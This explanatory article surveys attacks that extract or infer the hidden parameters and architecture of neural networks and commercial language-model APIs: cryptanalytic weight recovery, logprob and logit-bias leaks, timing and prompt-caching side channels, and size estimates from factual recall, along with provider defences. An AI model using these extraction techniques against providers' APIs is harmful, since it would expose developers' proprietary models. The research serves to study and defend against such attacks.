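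Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, though they suggest that an attacker might compare it before and after fine-tuning (extra training that a provider offers to customers) to learn what that service changes. They also saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers. The output matrix is the last step before the softmax and acts linearly, so an outsider can study it without knowing or choosing its inputs. The vector h that it multiplies is much harder to separate into its parts. In LLaMA 65B, h is the rescaled sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of 160 attention and feed-forward steps, and the outsider sees only the total.

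### How kinks reveal the weights of small networks

Methods for recovering whole networks start from the input instead. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services that returned precise confidence scores. One target was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. A customer can convert the probability back into the sum, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With ten inputs and a constant, eleven well-chosen requests are enough to solve for them all.

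A neural network has layers of such weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them. In the networks researchers have studied most, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If an input changes gradually, the output changes along a straight line until some neuron's sum crosses zero, where the slope changes abruptly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these changes in slope to recover the weights.

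For example, suppose that a network with two inputs and two neurons computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) + ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 6)

An attacker who sees only f holds x₂ at 0 and gradually raises x₁. At x₁ = 4, the slope jumps from 3 to 5, a change of 2. The attacker then holds x₁ at 4 and varies x₂, and at x₂ = 0 the slope jumps from −1 to 3, a change of 4. The second neuron adds the same amount to the slope on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't affect these changes. The first neuron's weights must therefore be in the ratio 2 to 4, or 1 to 2. Its sum is zero at (4, 0), so if the weights are 1 and 2, the constant is −4.

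Here too, the outputs do not fully determine the weights. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weight leaves f unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* that such changes preserve the function of any network of this kind. Researchers therefore try to recover a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every input, rather than the original weights and constants.

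The attacker also has to work out which side of the kink is active, because ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) change slope at the same place and by the same amount. Once the attacker knows the first layer's signs, they can calculate that layer's output for any input and treat the second layer as if it were the first. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as peeling off one layer at a time.

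Several groups developed these ideas at about the same time. In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed that an attacker who can obtain gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, can copy a two-layer ReLU network almost exactly. Jagielski and colleagues then estimated the gradients from pairs of nearly identical inputs, so their attack needed only ordinary queries. Rolnick and Kording studied the boundaries where the kinks occur. A first-layer neuron has a straight boundary, while a deeper neuron's boundary bends where it crosses that of an earlier one, so the pattern of boundaries contains information about the architecture.

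Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, in about 3 million queries and under an hour. In slides about the work, they said that hidden parameters can be extracted, but only if the network is small, fully connected and a few layers deep, with 64-bit arithmetic and fully precise inputs and outputs.

Depth was the main difficulty. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods rarely got past the third layer. Near a given kink, some neurons in the previous layer are inactive, so their connections have no effect there and the attacker cannot measure them. Kinks from deeper layers can also be mistaken for kinks from the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues addressed both problems and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons, though the copies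 were accurate on only 73 percent of the input space.

Shen and colleagues showed how to run the attack without knowing the architecture in advance. They guess the number of neurons in a layer, starting from one, and partly run the attack for each guess. In one test, an error measure fell by about seven orders of magnitude as soon as the guess passed the true number, much as the singular values of Q drop after the d-th. The largest network they attacked had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the faster version of the attack took 44 minutes and about 8 million queries.

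| Year | Network | Parameters | What the attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Small digit reader | 100,000 | The architecture |
| 2024 | Eight hidden layers of 256 neurons | 1.2 million | The architecture, and the size of every weight but not its sign |
| 2025 | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | about 25,000 | The architecture |
| 2026 | Two hidden layers of 64 neurons | about 55,000 | Only queries and raw outputs |
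| 2026 | One transformer block | 1,049,088 | The architecture, free choice of internal inputs and a direct view of the block's output |

In the second row's experiment, with 1.2 million parameters, Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered only the signs and assumed that an earlier method had already supplied the rest. Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier method did not work on networks that deep.

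Defences for small networks have not done well so far. TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu proposed in 2025, trains neurons to have similar weights, so that their kinks should coincide and be hard to separate. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that the kinks often remained separate. The original attack had recovered none of the first-layer neurons' weights because it grouped measurements from different neurons together. With a better grouping rule, they recovered the weights of every first-layer neuron, up to scale and sign, in all six networks they tested.

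### Five obstacles in language models

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why these attacks did not work on production language models. The models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input slightly and measure the slope of the output. They use activation functions other than ReLU. They contain attention, normalisation and residual connections (the running sum to which each layer adds). They are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers had recovered. Their APIs also return numbers with limited precision.

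The choice of activation function is no longer much of an obstacle. GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions common in language models, have no kinks but are nearly straight outside a narrow zone around zero. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) compares the straight zones on either side and finds some of these functions easier to attack than ReLU. It also shows that an unknown activation function can be identified from the outputs. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) instead measures how the output curves.

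Limited precision is also less of a barrier than it was. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work that overcame the rounding of outputs by measuring slopes over longer intervals. Other researchers have recovered parameters from networks that return only a label, such as "cat", with no score.

Researchers have made the most progress on attention and the other transformer components. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered complete blocks, each a single layer with its attention, feed-forward, normalisation and residual steps. The largest block they recovered had a width of 256, eight attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side) and 1,049,088 parameters. Earlier attacks on attention and feed-forward steps together had worked only on much smaller models.

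They began with inputs that make attention simple. If the last token's vector is zero, attention weighs all the tokens equally, and if there is only one token, it gets all the weight. From these inputs they worked out the combined effect of the heads and then the feed-forward weights. Next they sent sequences of different tokens, for which the outputs depend on the attention weights, and used the responses to separate the heads. Finally, they adjusted all the estimates together until the copy's outputs matched the original's. On new inputs, the outputs differed by at most 0.8 percent when the original ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format often used for language models. With 64-bit numbers, the difference was negligible.

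Even this recovery doesn't determine the original matrices. Attention compares tokens by multiplying a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, and only the product affects the output. A developer could multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other, as with W and the hidden vectors. Zheng and colleagues therefore recover the products.

Their setting is far from an API. The attacker could feed the block any list of real numbers and read its output directly, whereas an API customer can only choose tokens and sees the result after dozens of layers. The block was also synthetic and did nothing useful. Zheng and colleagues describe work from November 2026 by Lin and colleagues that recovered multi-layer transformers, but these too were small and synthetic. Lin and colleagues also ran them in 128-bit arithmetic and could read the final internal vector at every position.

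Model size and token inputs therefore remain the main obstacles. One layer of LLaMA 65B has about 800 million weights, more than 700 times as many as the block that Zheng and colleagues recovered, and the model has 80 layers. Faster computers and better algorithms might narrow that gap. Tokens look like the harder problem, because every attack on small networks depends on choosing inputs exactly where they are most informative. LLaMA's vocabulary allows only 32,000 choices at each position, and the outsider does not know which vector the model assigns to any of them. Long prompts allow an enormous number of combinations, but no one has shown how to use them to move the internal vectors to a chosen point.

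### Distillation copies behaviour, not weights

A competitor who wants a model's abilities does not need its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the original model many prompts and trains a new model to reproduce its answers. The new model can have a different width, depth and vocabulary, and distillation needs only text, which every API provides. Unlike recovering W alone, it produces a working model. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing weights is a greater threat to developers than distillation, but at present it seems to be a much smaller one.

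Distillation reveals almost nothing about the original's weights, because very different weights can produce the same answers. The symmetries described above are only the simplest case. Biswas and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers and synthetic networks by combining partial weight recovery with training on the original's labels. In 40 runs on two small networks, the copies gave the same label as the original for 98.9 to 99.9 percent of 5,000 new inputs. When the researchers stopped using the true weights to help determine the neurons' signs, the signs became less accurate but agreement on labels stayed high, so checking the copy's predictions would not have revealed the errors.

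Combining weight recovery with distillation can still help. On two networks trained to classify photographs, copies that started from partly recovered weights matched the originals more closely than purely distilled copies did, although they agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of inputs. Biswas and colleagues obtained those starting weights using privileged access to the originals' internals, so an outsider would probably do worse.

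Exact recovery also lets an attacker predict how the model will respond to inputs that no one has tried. If an attacker has found every neuron in a ReLU network, the copy will match the original even on unusual inputs, including those that trigger a hidden fault. A distilled model may have learned a different rule that happens to give the same answers on the training prompts, and its developer can find out only by testing more inputs.

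## What can still be inferred when the API shows almost nothing?

The 2024 method of measuring width needs both logit bias and logprobs, so providers can block it by withholding either, and most now do. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, which estimates width, depth and parameter count from only the logprob of each sampled token and the response time. It costs far more than the earlier method and gives rougher estimates, and they did not test it on any closed commercial model. On commercial APIs, researchers have so far used response times for a simpler task, determining whether one of OpenAI's models has a particular basic design.

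### Defences and what they cost users

Carlini and colleagues considered removing logit bias the simplest defence, because without it a customer cannot choose which tokens' logprobs to read. Finlayson and colleagues agreed that removing it would work, because no one knew how to recover full outputs without it. But developers use logit bias to keep a model's output in a fixed format, to steer the model without fine-tuning, and to ban words. OpenAI's instructions for developers give the example of using a bias of −100 to discourage the model from writing "time".

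Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would keep some of these uses. That would stop the attack only if the list were short or left the reported logprobs unchanged. Otherwise, a customer could ban the most likely tokens in successive batches and read the logprobs of the tokens that replaced them.

A milder option is to allow logit bias and logprobs, but not in the same request, so honest users could still use each one separately. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper with both, so this rule would make the attack more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

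Adding enough noise to the logits would also work, but it would make logprobs less useful to everyone. The noise would have to be the same each time a customer repeated a prompt, or the customer could remove it by averaging the answers. Ordinary rounding does not add enough noise. When Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, its width was just as easy to measure.

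A provider could instead limit the number of logit-bias requests per prompt. To hide any width up to 4,096 on an API that returns five logprobs, the limit would be about 820. The provider would need the same limit for models of different widths, since a limit tailored to each model would reveal its width. It would also have to record every customer's requests and pool the records across accounts, in case an attacker used many accounts. Keeping these records creates a privacy risk. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests would affect honest users less, but attackers have often evaded such systems.

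Changing the model itself is more thorough. If the output layer had a second, nonlinear step wider than the vocabulary, the logits would no longer be confined to d directions. But for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would have over 10 billion weights. Finlayson and colleagues point to models that read and write bytes instead of tokens, which have only a few hundred possible outputs, fewer than their width. A provider would have to train such a model from scratch.

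The easiest change to make is the padding that made GPT-2 Small look wider than it is. Ordinary users would hardly notice it, but it would mislead an honest auditor as well as someone trying to steal the model.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI chose a version of the rule against combining logit bias and logprobs. Logit bias still affects which tokens the model writes, but it no longer changes the reported logprobs, so customers can no longer use it to choose which logprobs they see. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to March 3, 2024. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noticed that the API could now list the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

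The change also affected developers who weren't trying to find the model's width. Some had been using a bias of 100 to make the API list the probabilities of the answers A to E in a multiple-choice question, and this stopped working.

Google also changed its API, but Carlini and colleagues do not describe how. Both companies have since withheld logprobs for their newest flagship models.

OpenAI's 2024 change still allowed a slower method, which is to search for the smallest bias that makes the model write a given token. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering one full output this way would take 800,000 requests, and that finding every direction in which the logits of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo can vary would cost about $16,000. Only one person has to pay this, because the directions can be published and reused. Anyone who has them can measure d logits for a new prompt and calculate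 the rest, just as the logits for A and B determine those for C and D in the toy model. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this makes each further output about 24 times cheaper.

### Bug or feature?

Finlayson and colleagues think providers did not need to change their APIs. They call the leak a feature, because even small changes to a model's weights alter the set of logits it can produce. Customers and auditors could use this to check whether a provider had changed a model, without seeing the weights. Providers could use it to prove that a model was theirs.

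They consider the harms small. A competitor who learns the width cannot use it to improve its own model or to recover the output matrix exactly. Full outputs do make it easier to train a copy of a model or to reconstruct a hidden prompt, but attackers could already do both.

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and told the affected companies before publishing. The main disagreement is over whether learning one layer will help recover others. So far it hasn't, which supports Finlayson and colleagues. Their argument is weaker on commercial harm, because they consider whether a rival could build a better model but not whether it could estimate the provider's costs. The risk to hidden prompts falls mostly on developers who build products on the API but have no say in what it reveals.

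Removing logprobs also makes the API less useful to some developers. One developer in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wanted them as a measure of the model's confidence and asked what to use instead.

### How NightVision estimates width

NightVision gets one logprob per request, for the token the model sampled. Measuring the rank requires a complete table of logprobs for the same tokens on every prompt, but different prompts tend to produce different tokens.

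Ellis and colleagues solve this with common-set prompting. They look for prompts that make the next token almost unpredictable, so that the model draws from as much of the vocabulary as possible. The prompts are strings of five random characters from sets such as emoji, Braille and Arabic script. A program changes the best ones one character at a time, keeping changes that lower the probability of the most likely next token.

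They also raise the temperature to 2. After one of these prompts, the 100 most likely tokens together had 68 percent of the probability at the normal temperature and 14 percent at 2.

They then send each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times and record the logprob of every token that appears. The resulting table of prompts and tokens still has many gaps, so a program repeatedly deletes the prompt or token with the largest share of gaps until none remain. The remaining tokens are the common set.

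The number of samples is large because a token has to turn up on every remaining prompt. If all v tokens were equally likely, D prompts with N samples each would on average share

v × (1 − (1 − 1/v)ᴺ)ᴰ

tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 prompts, it would take about 740,000 samples per prompt to get 4,096 shared tokens. Real probabilities are less even, which raises the number, while deleting the most difficult prompts lowers it.

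Ellis and colleagues next count the large singular values of the table. These shrink gradually, without the sharp drop seen in the 2024 data, so they look for a bend in the curve. They square the singular values and take the arctangent, which brings all the large ones to nearly the same height. Then they find the stretch where the curve begins to fall, choose the point within it where the curve bends downward most sharply, and round that point's position up to a multiple of 128.

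This worked well for OLMo-3 7B, an open-weight model with a width of 4,096. The stretch ran from 3,585 to 4,730, and the estimate was only a few dimensions off before rounding. Llama 3.1 8B has the same width, but its stretch ran from 1,655 to 3,077, so the estimate was certain to be too low. Even a million samples per prompt were too few. An outsider who didn't know the true width could check for this error by taking more samples and seeing whether the estimate kept rising.

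### From response time to depth and size

As a model reads a prompt, attention in each layer compares tokens with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length, ℓ. The work per comparison grows with the width. Ellis and colleagues therefore model the response time of a model with L layers as

T = βLℓ²d + α

where β depends mostly on the hardware and software, and α is a fixed delay. The rest of the work in each layer grows only in proportion to ℓ, so the relation holds only for long prompts. By their formula, attention becomes the larger part for Llama 3.1 8B at around 16,000 tokens.

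The outsider first times open-weight models with known dimensions to find β and α, then times the target at several prompt lengths. Together, these measurements give the product of the target's depth and width, and dividing by the estimated width gives the depth.

For example, suppose a reference model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the target's response time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ². If the target is also 4,096 wide, it has 48 layers. If the outsider underestimates its width as 3,072, they will infer 64 layers instead.

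To get the parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume that the target has the same proportions as Llama 3 8B, unless they know its real ones. The formula is then approximately

parameters ≈ 2vd + 13Ld²

where the first term covers the output matrix and a similar matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the target in the example has 11.5 billion parameters. The wrong width gives 8.6 billion, which is 25 percent too low, the same percentage error as in the width. The overestimated depth makes up for part of the mistake.

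With these default proportions, the formula underestimates the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, as the simpler formula based on width and depth did. Even with the correct width and depth, it would give just over 40 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

### How accurate the estimates are

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The width estimates were off by 23 percent on average and exactly right for four models. The researchers report average errors within 53 percent for depth and parameter count in models with more than 3 billion parameters. The errors often exceeded 100 percent for smaller models.

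For comparison, the last column below shows the average error from giving the same answer for every model, calculated from the dimensions that Ellis and colleagues list.

| Property | Models | NightVision's average error | Error of a fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | All 32 | 23% | 41% (always 2,048) |
| Depth | 19 above 3 billion parameters | within 53% | 17% (always 32 layers) |
| Parameter count | 19 above 3 billion parameters | within 53% | 50% (always 7 billion) |

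The width estimates clearly contain information. The depth estimates did worse than a fixed guess, and the parameter-count estimates did about as well as one. Most of the larger models have between 28 and 40 layers, so a fixed guess at depth was hard to beat. Timing might be more useful for closed models, whose depths probably vary more, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

Elsewhere, the paper reports some higher average errors. One set is about 40 percent for width, 25 percent for depth and 65 percent for parameter count. These averages exclude the smallest models, whose widths are the easiest to measure. Depth and parameter count were also calculated from the estimated width, so errors in width carried over. The 53 percent figure appears to come from tests that used the true width.

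NightVision did better on mixture-of-experts models, with an average width error of 9 percent. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because each token passes through only a few experts, but the models' small widths could explain it just as well. All the mixture-of-experts models they tested have widths between 1,024 and 2,048, and narrow models need fewer shared tokens. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 are at least three times as wide as the widest of these models.

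### What it would cost

NightVision used a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, nearly all of them to estimate the width. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4.1, which returns logprobs, at $3 per million input tokens. The attack would cost about $1.2 million at that price, and between $20,000 and $100,000 for a cheap model at $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens. In 2024, measuring the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $1,000.

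Time is also an obstacle. Each request in these tests used about 40 tokens, so 400 billion tokens means around ten billion requests. At a thousand per second, they would take almost four months. Most of the 40 tokens are a system prompt that never changes, so a discount for repeated text would reduce the bill but not the number of requests.

Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues. The comparison favors NightVision in two ways. It counts any width estimate within 30 percent as a success, although the earlier method was usually exact or off by one. It also assumes that the earlier method reads the whole vocabulary, when it needs only slightly more than d tokens, where d is the width. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, correcting the second point alone would make the gap about 24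 times larger.

The timing measurements are cheap by comparison. They took about 10 million tokens, or $30 at GPT-4.1's price, and using more tokens did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Would it work on a closed model?

Some commercial APIs still return the logprobs that NightVision needs. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. Those endpoints included the GPT-4.1 series and all of xAI's available models.

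Access to logprobs may not be enough for NightVision, which depends on rare tokens. A user in the thread about GPT-5 logprobs said that OpenAI hides the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20. If so, NightVision could not build its table from OpenAI's API. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that earlier GPT-5 models had rejected any top-p other than 0.98, which would rule out the rarest tokens. For flagship models that return only text, the width estimate is impossible, and timing alone gives at best the product of depth and width.

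Timing also has to be calibrated. Ellis and colleagues ran the models on their own machines, one request at a time, and averaged 100 measurements at each prompt length. The average error stayed at about 50 percent when the reference models ran on one type of Nvidia chip and the target on another, but they had corrected for the difference using other models that ran on the target's type of chip. A customer of a closed model usually doesn't know what hardware it runs on, how many chips share the work, or how many other requests the server is handling.

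Providers can also serve one model at several speeds. In October 2026, OpenAI added an "ultrafast" mode for GPT-6.1 Sol that shortens the time between output tokens. This mode may not affect the time before the first token, which is what NightVision measures. But a provider could speed up prompt processing in the same way.

The relation also depends on the model's design. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models needed their own value of β because many of their layers use a kind of attention whose computation doesn't grow with ℓ². Two of IBM's Granite models accepted only 4,096 tokens, too few for the relation to hold. An outsider would therefore need to know something about a closed model's design before drawing conclusions from its response times.

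### What prompt caching revealed about an OpenAI model

Timing is more reliable when the outsider compares two requests to the same model, because this requires no reference model or value of β. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used such a comparison in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* to learn about the design of text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search.

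Many providers save the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the server responds sooner. This works in a decoder-only model because each token takes in information only from earlier tokens, so changing the end of a prompt doesn't affect the results for its beginning. In an encoder, each token also takes in information from later ones, so changing the end changes the results for the whole prompt. Nearly all chat models are decoder-only, but embedding models can be either.

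Gu and colleagues made prompts of 5,000 random letters. They sent one prompt up to 25 times to get it into the cache, then timed another that had the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. They collected 250 response times this way and 250 for entirely new prompts, and tested whether the first group was faster. Their threshold allowed a false positive about once in a hundred million tests. One test on a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

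In September and October 2024, text-embedding-3-small responded faster to prompts that began the same way as an earlier prompt. The embedding still changed when the ending changed, so the server was not just returning a saved embedding. If the model is a transformer, as Gu and colleagues assume, it must be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The evidence is strong, but it settles only whether the model is decoder-only.

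Failing to detect caching is weak evidence about a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues detected none in embedding models from Google, Cohere and Mistral, but those models aren't necessarily encoders, since the providers may not have used a cache. The researchers also found no timing difference at DeepSeek, even though its API reported that it was reusing saved results.

When the API returned an embedding unusually fast, its values also often differed from the usual ones for the same prompt, by between 0.00001 and 0.0001. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI saved results at lower precision.

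"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" is mainly about privacy. It reports caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache between customers, so one customer could in principle find out whether another had sent a particular prompt. At least five providers made changes after being told, and OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's cache between organizations.

That fix doesn't hide the architecture, because a customer can run the same test using only their own prompts. To prevent this, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay the fast responses, and customers would lose the speed either way. Caching could also spoil NightVision's measurements, because Ellis and colleagues built long prompts by repeating a fixed passage, and a server that had cached the beginning of a prompt would not have to process it again.

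### Other timing attacks

Most other recent timing attacks on language models target users' text. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes attacks that infer word lengths from the sizes of encrypted packets, or an answer's language from how long the answer takes.

Some of these attacks exploit speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a faster method draft several tokens for it to check at once. The number of drafted tokens the model accepts varies with the text. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that someone watching the network traffic could use this variation to identify queries with over 90 percent accuracy. The traffic reveals something about how the provider serves the model, but not the model's width or depth.

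Carlini and colleagues mention a 2020 attack that recovered the size of every hidden layer in a model. The attacker's program had to run on the same server as the model, which an API customer cannot arrange.

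## Can a model's size be estimated from what it knows?

Larger language models generally answer more questions about obscure facts correctly than smaller ones do. In 2026, two researchers used this pattern to estimate how many parameters closed models have. Their methods need only the text an API returns, not logprobs, but the results are rough. The best-known estimate puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters.

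### Why facts need parameters

A model can calculate 17 × 23 by a general method, but it can know that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810 only if it stored that fact in its parameters during training. Each parameter can hold a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two measurements of this limit. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used synthetic facts and found that models store about 2 bits per parameter, while Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models.

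A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits. A model that stored a billion such years would need at least 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 2.5 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Asking a model a billion questions is impractical, and Li asks only 1,400. At 9 bits each, the answers would fit into about 6,300 parameters, so the storage limit alone is almost useless for estimating the size of a commercial model. Li instead treats the questions as a sample and estimates a closed model's size by comparing its score with those of open-weight models of known size.

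Ordinary benchmarks don't work well for estimating a model's size, because better training raises scores without adding parameters. Under the proposed "densing law", capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Scores on questions about obscure facts rose by only 0.13 points a month across 100 open-weight models, compared with the 1.29 points the densing law predicts. That increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

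### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has seven tiers of 200 questions each. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, and these are mostly easy because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 come from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and 345 ask about computer scientists. For each scientist, the model being tested has to name their field and a paper, system, institution or co-author, because the field alone would be easy to guess.

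Six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine each question's tier. A question that Qwen 3 32B gets wrong and Qwen 3 235B gets right goes into the fourth tier, and one that all six models get wrong goes into the seventh. The question about the capital of Norway is in the first tier, the one about the founding of Eliot is in the fifth, and the one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada) is in the seventh. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

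### The first version and its critics

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a refusal counted as zero. Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models and used it to estimate that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters.

In May, two independent researchers, Sturgeon and Chan, reproduced the results from Li's published code and found two serious problems. The first was that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper allowed negative scores. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, gets 150 wrong and refuses 40. Its tier score should be −0.70, but the code would record 0, which raises its overall score by 0.10. Large models usually had negative scores only in the hardest one or two tiers, while small models had them in more, so the change raised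 small models' overall scores more. This flattened the line, and on a flatter line a high score implies a much larger model.

The second problem was that 131 of the questions, over 9 percent, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Most of these asked about a researcher who shared a name with another researcher. One question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, had an outdated answer.

After correcting both problems, Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They did not consider this estimate reliable either, and took it as evidence that the results depend heavily on method. Removing the floor also worsened the line's fit to the open-weight models, lowering R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains, from 0.917 to 0.815.

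Li accepted the criticism and recalculated the estimate with different penalties, with and without the floor, and with different sets of open-weight models. The results for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Removing the floor alone lowered the estimate from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion, so the ambiguous questions probably mattered much less. Li said that no point estimate was honest and that the paper should have given a range. An AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and no one else had reviewed them before Li posted the paper.

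The scoring in the revised paper has no penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can't be negative and the floor makes no difference. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions and fitted the line to 93 open-weight models, with an R² of 0.910. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

### Turning a score into a size

The revised line is

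A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

where A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. To estimate a closed model's size, Li solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700 billion. Because the result is an exponent, small changes in the score or the line have a large effect:

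| Score | Line | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| 82.6% | As published | 4.7 trillion |
| 83.6% | As published | 5.4 trillion |
| 87.6% | As published | 9.7 trillion |
| 77.6% | As published | 2.3 trillion |
| 82.6% | 10% flatter, unchanged at 100 billion | 7.2 trillion |
| 82.6% | 10% steeper, unchanged at 100 billion | 3.3 trillion |

To test the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn, fitted the line to the other 92 and used it to estimate the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true size. The 90 percent interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

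The revised paper is still inconsistent about these errors. Its text describes Nemotron-70B as one of the worst misses, with an estimate seven times too high, but its results table lists an estimate only 1.2 times too high.

### Total or active parameters?

For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predicted the score better than active ones, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. This makes sense if the models store facts across all their experts. Sturgeon and Chan pointed out that the gap in R² partly reflects how little the active counts varied. The median errors in the first version were much closer, at a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

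Even so, this method can detect something that an estimate from width cannot. The table below compares it with the formula based on width and depth on the five mixture-of-experts models from earlier, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | From width and depth | From obscure facts | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4 | 16 | 20.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.6 | 106 | 116.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.4 | 68 | 46.7 |
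| GLM-5 | 35 | 1,300 | 744 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 642 | 671 |

All five estimates from obscure facts are within a factor of two of the true total. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because open-weight models like these were also used to fit the line.

### Where the errors come from

The estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate the line beyond the data. The largest open-weight model that Li used, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a third of the estimate for GPT-5.5. The line also can't stay straight forever, because no model can score above 100 percent. GPT-5.5 answers at least 95 percent of the questions in each of the first five tiers, so nearly all further improvement has to come from the last two. There is little evidence from open-weight models of how fast scores in those two tiers rise at this size.

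Refusals can make a model look much smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent overall, which corresponds to 49 billion parameters on the line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion. Li attributes most of the gap to the newer model's greater caution. Switching reasoning on or off can also change the estimate. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was 2.2 trillion parameters with reasoning and 181 billion without, although the weights were the same.

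Scoring choices can change whether one model looks larger than another. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a one-point penalty and the floor, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion, because GPT-4.1 guesses more often. The two scoring rules fit the open-weight models about equally well, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either.

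Two models of the same size can also know different facts if their developers trained them on different text or repeated the same text a different number of times. Li estimated DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1.5 trillion parameters, 5.4 times its true size of 284 billion. If the estimate for GPT-5.5 were too high by the same factor, its true size would be about 870 billion parameters, well below the published interval.

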